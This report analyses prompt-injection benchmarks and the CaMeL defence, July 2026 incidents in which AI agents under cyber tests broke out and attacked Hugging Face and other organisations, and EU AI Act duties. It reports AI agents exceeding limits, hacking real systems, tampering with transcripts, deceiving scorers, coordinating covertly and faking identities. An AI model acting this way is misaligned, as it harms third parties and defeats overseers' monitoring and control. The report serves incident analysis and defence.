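| Coding, Gray Swan's adaptive attacker | 200 | 0% | 0% |
| Web browsing, Anthropic's own test | 10 | 2.83% | 0.77% |
| Tool use, Gray Swan's benchmark | 100 | 14.8% | Not reported |
| Computer use, a stronger adaptive attacker | 200 | 85.7% | 64.3% |

An advertiser could truthfully claim that 200 attempts to hijack this model all failed, even if a competitor truthfully cited an 86% success rate for hijackers.

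The attack success rate can depend as much on the attacker as on the kind of work. In the first computer-use test, no attack on Opus 4.5 with extended thinking succeeded in 200 attempts. Anthropic and Gray Swan concluded that the test had become too easy and built a stronger attacker, which succeeded on 78.6% of the goals against the same model. Anthropic expects lower rates in real use, because the stronger attacker is optimised against Claude and the scenarios are simplified so that the model always encounters the planted text.

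The number of goals also matters. All the 200-attempt results for computer use are multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that the test had only 14 goals. If so, the drop from 71.4% for Opus 4.5 to 64.3% for Opus 4.6, both with safeguards and without extended thinking, is a difference of only one goal.

Even within one test, the attack success rate depends on whether the tester counts attempts or scenarios. In the browser test, attacks on Opus 4.5 with extended thinking succeeded in 6.4% of attempts but in 18.8% of scenarios, because an attack on a scenario counts as successful if any of its ten attempts succeeds. A developer that publishes the rate per attempt will therefore look better than one that publishes the rate per scenario.

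The browser test shows that safeguards that stop more attacks can also raise more false alarms. With Anthropic's updated safeguards, attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in 0.77% of scenarios (three of 389), compared with 0.26% (one of 389) with the older ones. But the updated safeguards raised about a fifteenth as many false alarms in real traffic, which is probably a good trade for most customers.

Later models have done better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports, citing the system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, that no attack on a browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. In a Gray Swan test of planted instructions, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated September 22, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt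 injection test. Anthropic also found that Opus 5.5, without its usual safeguards, refused malicious requests less often than the other models in the comparison, and warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. A model can therefore get better at resisting instructions planted by outsiders while getting worse at refusing malicious requests from its users.

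Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is an excellent result, but it doesn't show that prompt injection is solved. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of what browser agents encounter, the true share of vulnerable ones could be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. But Anthropic selected the scenarios, and the result covers only attackers that exist today. The success rate in the computer-use test had also reached zero before a stronger attacker raised it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

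OpenAI's own results show a different weakness. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that direct injection in conversation rarely worked on GPT-5.6, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often. An insurer that looked only at the first result would underestimate its risk, because its customers' e-mails reach the assistant as outside content.

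Results from outside the developers' reports are scarcer and usually older. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a ranking on a website that collects benchmark results, lists five models tested in May 2026. Attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, 16.6% against the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, 27.2% against GPT-5.3-Codex and 29.6% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. All of these models have successors.

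The 10.7% for Opus 4.6 can't be compared directly with the 0% or the 85.7% in Anthropic's card, because the attacks, tasks and number of attempts differ. The ranking of the models within LivePI is more informative, because they all faced the same test. It supports Anthropic's claim to be ahead of its competitors in resisting hijacking, at least in the spring of 2026. Claude also ranked first in Gray Swan's 2025 benchmark, although Anthropic, which sells Claude, chose to publish that comparison.

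### Keeping instructions and data apart

Research cited in Anthropic's system cards found that adaptive testing defeated many published defences. Filters and further training both rely on a model to identify whether a sentence in an e-mail is an instruction. The CaMeL design takes this decision away from the model, much as the discoverer of the first Copilot flaw had recommended.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) classes CaMeL as an example of the "dual LLM" pattern, which divides the work between two models. Suppose a clerk at the insurer asks the assistant to refund whatever a customer paid after cancelling her policy:

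1. A planning model sees the clerk's request but not the customer's e-mail. It writes a short program: find the cancellation date in the e-mail, look up later payments, and refund them to the account on file.
2. A second model reads the e-mail and returns the date. It has no tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It labels each piece of data with its origin and, before every tool call, checks the labels against rules that the insurer has set.

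The planning model never reads the e-mail, and the model that reads it cannot make payments, so a hidden instruction to pay somebody else would have no effect. Some tasks need an account number from an e-mail. The software would then label the number as coming from outside, and a rule could hold the payment until a clerk approved it.

CaMeL's control is more precise than cutting a program off from the network. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox lets an agent send e-mail, a hijacked agent can send confidential data in a plausible e-mail. CaMeL can allow e-mail in general but block an e-mail that would send one customer's payment record to an address that came from another customer's message.

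With CaMeL, the agent completes fewer tasks, but *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls the reduction "comparatively modest" in AgentDojo. The paper also reports that CaMeL was far more secure there than three simpler defences: limiting the agent's tools, marking untrusted text, and repeating the user's request after that text.

A program written in advance works well for refunds, which follow the same steps each time, but badly when the steps depend on what a document contains, as when a clerk asks the assistant to do whatever a hospital's covering letter requires. An insurer can measure how CaMeL affects the number of tasks completed by running its ordinary requests with and without it. If the assistant completes 180 of 200 requests without CaMeL and 164 with it, clerks have 16 more to do by hand. The insurer may accept that extra work for payments but not for sorting the post.

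CaMeL does not check whether the contents of an e-mail are true. The customer could write that she cancelled in January when she cancelled in March, and the program would refund two months too many. This is ordinary fraud, which the program can prevent with an ordinary check of the date against the insurer's records.

There are technical problems too. The planning model writes its program in a restricted form of the programming language Python. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL*, some of Python's features make it hard to prove where information will flow, and a simpler language designed for security would allow stronger guarantees. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* examines what happens when several agents work together. If one agent reads a planted instruction in a database and passes the text to another, the second may treat it as a request from a trusted agent, so the labels would have to stay attached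 to the text.

### What a model's score tells a deployer

A hijacking score helps a deployer choose between models if each was tested in the same way, with the same number of attempts and the same safeguards. It can also show that a new version of a model performs worse on the test than the previous one. It is much less useful for other purposes, because the tester had to invent the tools, the data and the attacker.

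Suppose the insurer can choose between two models, and in a published test attackers hijack the first in 3% of cases and the second in 6%. If the first has a key to the whole payments system and the second can issue refunds only to the account on file, the second is safer for the insurer's money, because most successful hijacks would just send customers refunds they were not owed. Using the first model with the narrower access would be safer still.

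The tested model may also have more or less protection than the developer's own products. Anthropic reports that added safeguards reduced the success rate of hijacking attempts against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4% in its browser tests. The company turns such safeguards on by default in many of its own agent products. An insurer that builds its own assistant on the same model needs to find out whether the safeguards are included.

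Commentators disagree about how impressive the scores are but give deployers much the same advice. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, doubts that training models to resist is the right approach and wants applications designed on the assumption that a motivated attacker will succeed. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, considers the same results substantial progress but still tells users to plan how to contain the damage. Evidence from 2026 further supports Mowshowitz's view of the models, but the advice still holds. A 2% success rate after 15 attempts is low for one attacker with one target, but a criminal who sends the same message to 10,000 companies would be satisfied with a much lower rate.

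Hijacking tests are nevertheless easier to share than tests for dangerous abilities, because a developer and an insurer both want to know whether an agent will follow a planted instruction. The insurer can apply AgentDojo's method to a copy of its own inbox with invented customers, using twenty routine requests and the ten outcomes it fears most, such as a payment to an unknown account. Pairing each request with each outcome gives 200 cases. A testing firm could run each case several times, then adapt the cases to the weaknesses it finds.

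The insurer should record how often the assistant completes its intended task, how often it attempts what the attacker wanted, and how often the attempt succeeds with the refund limit and other controls switched on. If the assistant attempts forbidden payments in 8 cases and the payment system rejects all 8, the model can be hijacked, but the insurer's controls currently block the payments. The developer would still want to know about the 8 attempts, since another customer may have no refund limit.

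## OpenAI and Hugging Face: a frontier test that became a company's security incident

Agents in AgentDojo can steal only simulated money. In July 2026, however, agents that OpenAI was testing for their ability to carry out cyberattacks broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had no part in the test. It had to deal with the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

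### From the test to the admission

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can attack software. In each task, the model must exploit one specified flaw in a program to obtain a flag, a hidden string of characters that proves the attack worked. To measure a model's full ability, OpenAI runs the test without the filters that block such work in its products. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use.

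OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got past their isolation. The dates in the table come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), OpenAI's (2026) statement of July 21, and OpenAI's technical report of August 26.

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7–8 | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests after an outage, and agents reach the internet |
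| 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects the intrusion and shuts them out |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion and attributes it to AI agents of unknown origin |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data is affected |
| 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to start shutting the test down |
| 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and contacts the company |
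| 21 | OpenAI admits publicly that its models were responsible |

The agents ran commands on 41 of the server processes that handle datasets at Hugging Face. In less than 13 hours, they went from running commands on one of these processes to having administrator-level access to several groups of servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories and some private data, and collected credentials for other systems. When it disclosed the intrusion, Hugging Face had found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets.

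OpenAI's alert on July 19 was about agents attacking its own research systems, and the company discovered the connection to Hugging Face while investigating those attacks. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after July 13, the company might have taken much longer to find it.

### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI first said that the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two of them from METR and the third from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, reached a somewhat different conclusion in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had turned an internal service into a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

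Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the specified flaw gave no way to reach the flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out the flags by other means, but they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how such a scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags days earlier and passed without attacking anyone.

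At the height of the attack, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board joined in. A few refused. Those that took part often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical or outside their task, but went ahead because it would help the others. In one example from OpenAI, an agent held back because its instructions did not cover a real company's systems, then continued when another agent posted "GO". It mistook that message for permission, much as a hijacked agent mistakes a stranger's e-mail for its user's request.

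Wijk and colleagues had good access, with limits. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and read about 1,300 transcripts, which are records of an agent's reasoning and actions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some drafting and editing decisions.

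The three investigators had far more text than they could read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of it. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the model misled them, although they noticed no case of this. Their counts of agents and messages are therefore probably more reliable than their account of motives, which depends more on the model's summaries. They could not run the research model themselves. They also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards work, or whether the claims in OpenAI's report are correct.

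### How Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and a combination of these alerts revealed the intrusion. The company fixed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected servers, replaced credentials and informed law enforcement. It also changed its alerting so that a serious alarm reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week. The intrusion took place mostly over a weekend, so the first warnings may have gone unread for a time, although Hugging Face does not say when it detected the intrusion.

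Hugging Face's staff then used AI agents to work out what the intruder had done. The agents went through more than 17,000 recorded events, built a timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of days.

Hugging Face may not have stopped most of the attackers itself. Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of the agents, including the attack's most important coordinators, stopped running at about 01:30 UTC on July 12. The investigators don't know why, but suspect that something outside the agents' control ended their runs. Activity had already fallen considerably when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13, so it is hard to tell how well its defences would have worked against the whole group.

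### Safeguards that blocked the defenders

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading models from commercial providers. This meant sending them large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The company then switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), on its own machines. This also kept the attack records, and the credentials they mentioned, inside the company.

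Hugging Face did not name the providers, so it is not clear whether OpenAI's filters were among those that blocked it and delayed its investigation. But the attackers faced no such filters, because OpenAI had switched them off for the test.

The filters are meant to stop criminals who use a provider's public service. These attackers were not using one, so the incident doesn't show that the filters are useless. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". But the incident does show that the filters hinder defenders, and that this can happen when defenders have the least time to deal with it.

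Simply relaxing the filters would not solve the problem, because attackers and defenders often send the same material. If a provider made an exception for anyone who claimed to be investigating an intrusion, criminals would make the same claim. A provider could let its model explain attack records but not write new attacks, though a clear explanation of how an attack worked can also help someone repeat it.

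Approving defenders individually, as Anthropic does, works better but takes time. On July 21, five days after Hugging Face published its first findings, OpenAI announced that it had admitted the company to its programme for trusted security users. Once the insurer's security team has such access, it could submit the records of a closed incident to see whether the model will analyse them. If the model refuses, the team can look for another model before the next incident.

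An open-weight model is a sensible backup, and Hugging Face recommends having one tested and ready. This is easier for a company that works with such models every day than for an insurer, which would need suitable hardware and somebody who can run the model. The insurer could instead ask the security firm it would call in an emergency which models the firm uses and whether it has tried them on attack records.

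The attack also depended partly on ordinary mistakes with credentials, as the theft from Salesloft Drift did. The agents found 14 working credentials belonging to Hugging Face users on the public internet. Any organisation can search public sites for its own credentials and cancel those it finds.

ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for the details of the attack and for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences. OpenAI published a detailed account a month later.

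### Why the early signs did not stop the test

OpenAI had several warnings before the intrusion. In May, agents in training began leaving messages for one another in the internal service, and some found ways to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both in late May. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using the message board during an ExploitGym test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

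The service failed on July 4 under the agents' heavy use. Responders then found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, removed credentials, blocked the known weaknesses and rebuilt it. The rebuild also erased the messages. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on July 7. A day later, agents were online again and had set up another message board. Like Microsoft's repairs to Copilot, these repairs closed particular routes but did not change what caused the agents to look for them.

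According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response in early July were not aware of the message board or did not see its significance. The team in May and the responders in June had seen the board, but the information did not reach the people who decided whether to restart the tests. OpenAI has not explained why and is still reviewing its procedures. It acknowledges that such behaviour did not fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents, and that it should have responded faster to some early signs.

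Another likely reason is that a cyber test is supposed to produce suspicious activity, so staff who trace an alert to the test can easily stop there. They also need to ask whether the agents stayed within the test's limits. Similarly, if an insurer tests its own assistant and traces an alert to the test, someone should still check that the assistant dealt only with the invented customers.

OpenAI is now writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve its restart. These rules may matter as much as better detection, since the alert in June did reach the on-call staff.

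### Whether product safeguards would have helped

The agents in the test lacked several protections that OpenAI's customers get. After the incident, OpenAI examined how much three of those protections would have helped.

OpenAI created a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. Using the system prompt and surrounding software from one of OpenAI's products could reduce this rate more than 100-fold, compared with the simpler prompts that OpenAI uses to test research models. OpenAI identifies the product as ChatGPT in one place and as Codex, its coding agent, in another. The Codex system prompt, among other things, encourages the model to stay within bounds.

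A hundredfold reduction is large, but OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and doesn't publish the rate before or after. If 5% of 20,000 agents would normally attack systems outside their task, a hundredfold reduction would cut the number from 1,000 to ten. Ten may be enough to cause a similar incident, because a single agent started the main message board and another found the credentials for Hugging Face. But most of the attackers joined after seeing what others had done, so a smaller group might have attracted far fewer followers. OpenAI doesn't say which model it tested. It stopped all use of the research model on July 25, so the result may come from a different one. OpenAI would still need isolation, because an agent can break written instructions, as the one at PocketOS did.

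OpenAI then applied its action reviewer to records of the incident. The reviewer is a second model that checks certain actions before an agent carries them out, and either blocks the risky ones or asks the user to confirm them. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record OpenAI tested, but OpenAI does not say how many records it used or how many harmless actions the reviewer would also have flagged. In a live test, an agent would also have noticed that it had been blocked and might have tried something else, which a test on records cannot show.

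The third safeguard is a monitor that reads a model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while it works. OpenAI already used such monitors on many training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on these tests. It concludes that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. The alert would have helped only if staff had then stopped the test, which they did not do in June. Under OpenAI's new thirty-minute rule, they would be more likely to stop it.

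OpenAI already knew what had happened when it ran these checks, and it used that knowledge to improve its monitoring for the investigation. A monitor that finds a known attack may miss the next one, or raise so many false alarms that staff stop responding. If a test produced a million actions a day and the monitor wrongly flagged one in a thousand, staff would get a thousand false alarms a day. A fairer check would be to run the monitor unchanged on records of incidents at other organisations and publish both the hits and the false alarms.

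The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) concludes in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that reading a model's reasoning is not enough to detect cheating. Every model it tested tried to cheat in some of its cyber tests, often without mentioning it in their reasoning. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that GPT-5.4's cheating rate was 14.1%. When AISI asked the models about the cheating afterwards, they did not reliably admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI's conclusion applies fully to any system that relies on reasoning alone, but less to OpenAI's monitor, which also examines actions.

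The records may also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had altered to misrepresent what had happened. All the cases they found were small trials. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed reached the logs that its graders and monitors use. Both statements can be true if the monitors use a different record from the one the investigators read. This is another reason for deployers to keep logs where agents can't edit them.

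Some of these safeguards suit research better than others. OpenAI's product filters would have flagged the agents' work, but they would also have flagged the permitted attacks, because ExploitGym consists of attacks. OpenAI could not have measured what it wanted to with the filters on. A monitor that alerts staff does not affect the test result until somebody intervenes, so there was little reason to leave it off. The kind of account monitoring that caught GTG-1002 would not have helped, because it is designed to detect misuse by customers and these agents were OpenAI's own.

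### Similar incidents at other organisations

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to review its own cyber tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations in all. Meta and AISI disclosed incidents soon afterwards.

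| | Why the models had internet access | What they did outside the test | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | They got past their isolation | Broke into Hugging Face | Misaligned behaviour, missing safeguards and security flaws |
| Anthropic | A mistake in the test setup | Broke into three organisations | Mainly an operational failure |
| Meta | A mistake in the test setup | Broke into one company | A wrong setting during outside testing |
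| AISI | AISI allowed it | Tried to deceive people and spread malicious code | A persistent agent, a hard task and too little monitoring |

Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. Claude therefore treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation but stopped when it identified the target as real.

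Two of the affected organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. An absence of reports is therefore weak evidence that no incident has occurred. Anthropic states that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked this behaviour, but it gives no test results to support this.

Meta's case also involved Irregular. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026), Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" that gave its model internet access, which the model used to exploit a flaw in another company's service. CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* adds that the model altered the other company's internal systems. Irregular replied that this was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed and that the model had not escaped from a closed environment. Meta told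 Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full account once it had all the facts.

Google later confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May during another test by Irregular. According to a report quoted by Willison, Google said the model stopped in each case after determining that the systems belonged to a real company. Irregular's part in all these cases shows that a developer can have the same kind of supplier problem as the companies that connected Drift to Salesforce, and a single faulty test setup can affect several developers at once.

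AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a different kind of case, because the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access. It ran one cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Nine of those runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5 (about 21%), and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (about 3%). These rates are a poor guide to the difference between the models because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

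In the most serious attempt, an agent created false identities and used them to press a volunteer on a public open-source software project to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on July 28, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. The behaviour had begun on July 25. A monitor designed to follow the test as it ran might have caught it sooner, but AISI had none. AISI found no resulting harm, but concedes that in several cases only a person's alertness had prevented it. CyberScoop reports that on the day of AISI's disclosure, OpenAI acknowledged further incidents that AISI and Irregular had reported.

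### A security failure or misalignment

Much about the OpenAI incident looks like a security failure. The company set thousands of persistent agents to work on attacks, some of them impossible, and relied on a shared service with undiscovered flaws to contain them. All the agents originally used the same credential for that service. Narrower access and a second barrier might have contained them whatever they tried. Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a related objection to calling such models "rogue": a tester who gives a model a goal that may involve breaking into systems should not be surprised when it breaks into real ones.

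That objection applies more to Anthropic's incidents than to OpenAI's. Anthropic had told Claude that everything it could reach was simulated and had not limited where it could look. Even so, in all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the company was real, but it carried on. OpenAI's agents had clearer limits, since they were instructed to use only the specified flaw and Hugging Face was not a target. Many wrote that they were going too far, and at least a fifth of those whose transcripts the investigators examined showed interest in altering the record of their actions to deceive the scorer.

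OpenAI also found causes in the research model's training. During one training run, the model increasingly cheated and tried to probe the surrounding systems, and it was sometimes rewarded for it. Impossible tasks made the problem worse but do not fully explain it. In AISI's tests, agents sometimes overstepped their limits even when they had the information needed to solve the task properly.

The evidence of misalignment is stronger here than in the Replit and PocketOS cases, because investigators could read what the agents wrote before they acted instead of relying on an explanation that an agent produced afterwards. Weak security let the agents reach Hugging Face, but it does not explain why they tried. Their aim was only to pass a test, and there is no sign that they had a long-term plan of their own, but they knew the limits of their task and ignored them on a large scale.

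The companies' own descriptions deserve some caution. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", which is frank but also draws attention to how capable its models are. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins said OpenAI's first statement was above all a PR announcement. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained instead that few people were willing to face what the incident implied. Its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Anthropic calls its own incidents operational failures, which is the more comfortable explanation for the company because it puts less blame on the model.

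OpenAI can isolate a test environment almost completely, but an insurer cannot isolate an assistant that has to read customers' e-mails and pay refunds. The insurer therefore depends more on the assistant stopping when it cannot complete a task within its permissions. OpenAI is now training its models to report a broken task or ask for help instead of looking for a workaround.

The insurer can check for this in its tests on invented customers by including requests that the assistant cannot properly complete, such as refunding a payment whose record is missing. It should count how often the assistant reports the problem, how often it makes up a record, and how often it looks for access it was not given.

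## The EU AI Act: separate duties for model developers and deployers

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, makes compulsory some of the safety work that companies usually do by choice, such as an insurer testing its assistant on invented customers. It places one set of duties on developers of general-purpose models and another on companies that make or use certain applications. As of December 2026, the developers' duties apply, but the EU has postponed most of the duties on applications until December 2027 or later.

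### Four groups and their duties

The Act calls a company a "provider" if it develops a model or an application, or has one developed, and then sells it or puts it to use under its own name (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 26*). OpenAI is the provider of its models, and an insurer that builds its own assistant is the provider of that assistant. The insurer is also the deployer, because it uses the assistant in its work.

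Developers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, must document how they trained and tested them. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires developers to show this documentation to the authorities on request. They must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. In addition, they have duties on copyright and must publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models need not provide the documentation unless the model poses "systemic risk".

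Systemic risk is the Act's nearest equivalent to frontier risk. Article 51 presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A common rule of thumb estimates this number by multiplying the model's parameters (its adjustable values) by the number of training tokens, and then by six. By this estimate, a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just above the threshold. A developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model lacks the relevant capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also classify models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

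artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists the additional duties for these models. Developers must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and intrusion.

The Act's "high-risk" class covers particular uses of AI, regardless of how capable the model is, and is unrelated to OpenAI's High threshold. Annex III lists uses such as hiring, education and credit assessment, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Providers of high-risk applications must manage risks, assess whether the application meets the Act's requirements, attach the CE mark that the EU requires on many products, and register the application. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* lists some of these duties.

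Deployers of high-risk applications have fewer duties than providers. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people and monitor how the application performs.

| | Developers of systemic-risk models | Providers of high-risk applications | Deployers of high-risk applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including simulated attacks | Assess the application before release | Check that input data they control suits the purpose |
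| Monitoring | Assess and reduce systemic risks; keep track of incidents | Follow a written monitoring plan after release | Watch the application; stop using it if it presents a risk; keep logs for at least six months |
| Incident reports | To the EU's AI Office, without undue delay | To national authorities, normally within 15 days | To the provider at once, then to the authorities |
| Human oversight | No specific duty | Design the application so that people can oversee it | Give trained people the authority to oversee it |
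| Cybersecurity | Protect the model and its infrastructure | Make the application resistant to attack | No separate duty beyond following the instructions; other laws may apply |

Most of the applications in the incidents since 2023 would not count as high-risk. Annex III does not cover an assistant that summarises e-mail, a coding agent or a chatbot that explains air fares. If the insurer sold car policies in Ireland, its refund assistant would not be high-risk either, but a tool that priced health insurance for individuals would be. The Act therefore leaves much application-level risk to data protection law, contracts and court rulings like the one against Air Canada.

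### A bank that builds a credit tool

Suppose a bank in Dublin buys access to a general-purpose model and uses it to build a tool that reads an applicant's payslips and bank statements and recommends whether to give her a loan. Assessing a person's creditworthiness is a high-risk use, and the wording in Statewatch's *Annex I* exempts only tools that detect financial fraud. Adding a fraud check would not exempt the bank's tool. The law firm William Fry explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, a credit-assessment tool is high-risk whatever else it does.

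Once the high-risk rules apply, the duties divide as follows:

- The model's developer gives the bank information about the model's abilities and limits. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer also tests and secures it.
- As provider of the tool, the bank manages its risks, documents it, assesses it, registers it and reports serious incidents. It can carry out the assessment itself, since only biometric uses in Annex III currently involve an outside assessor.
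- As deployer, the bank appoints staff to oversee the tool, keeps its logs and tells applicants that it uses AI in the decision. It must also assess the effect on their fundamental rights.

The bank becomes the provider by building the tool and using it under its own name, even if it doesn't change the model. If it had bought a finished credit tool, it would normally be only the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways it could then become the provider: putting its own name on the tool, modifying it substantially, or using an ordinary application for a high-risk purpose. The last could happen by accident. A loan officer might ask the bank's general chat assistant to rank applicants, and so use it for credit assessment. If the bank adopts the practice, it takes on a provider's duties.

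The bank may also become the developer of a new general-purpose model if it changes the model itself. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that this happens if the change takes more than a third of the computing used for the original training. Fine-tuning the 200-billion-parameter model on 50,000 old applications of 2,000 tokens each would use about a hundred-thousandth of the original computing, far below that threshold. However, the guidelines are not binding, and the Commission's *General FAQ* notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

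"Substantial modification" of an application is harder to define. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the AI Office was still writing guidelines on it in June 2026. A developer may also replace the model behind the bank's tool with a newer version, changing the tool's behaviour even though the bank has changed nothing. The bank can reduce this problem by buying access to a fixed version and repeating its tests before moving to the next.

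If the tool is found to reject applicants of one nationality unfairly, this could be a "serious incident", a category that includes breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives providers at most 15 days to report such an incident, ten if someone has died, and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The period starts when the provider or deployer learns of the incident. Because banks already report serious computer failures under other EU rules, breaches of fundamental rights may be the only incidents this bank has to report under the Act.

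The bank must tell the authorities before it alters the tool in a way that could hide the cause. OpenAI's rebuild of its internal service in July 2026 erased the messages its agents had exchanged, and a similar repair by the bank could break this rule. It would be safer to stop using the tool, save a copy with its logs, and make the repair afterwards.

If the bank had bought a finished tool, it would have to inform the vendor first. Draft guidance described in Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* would require the bank to file the report itself if the vendor did not answer within 24 hours.

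### What applies in December 2026

The bank does not have to do most of this yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules in Annex III to fixed later dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before those rules were due to apply.

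| Duties | Apply from | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier bans on harmful uses; AI literacy | February 2, 2025 | In force; the omnibus softened the literacy duty |
| General-purpose models, with or without systemic risk | August 2, 2025 | In force; models already on sale by then have until August 2, 2027 |
| Telling people about contact with AI and about deepfakes | August 2, 2026 | In force |
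| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | August 2, 2026 | In force; the extra time for older applications ended on December 2 |
| Bans on AI for sexual images made without consent and for child abuse material | December 2, 2026 | Just in force |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as credit assessment | December 2, 2027 | Postponed from August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 | Postponed from August 2027 |

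The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, notes that the rules on high-risk incidents take effect later. For now, the Act therefore imposes stricter requirements on frontier developers than on most deployers.

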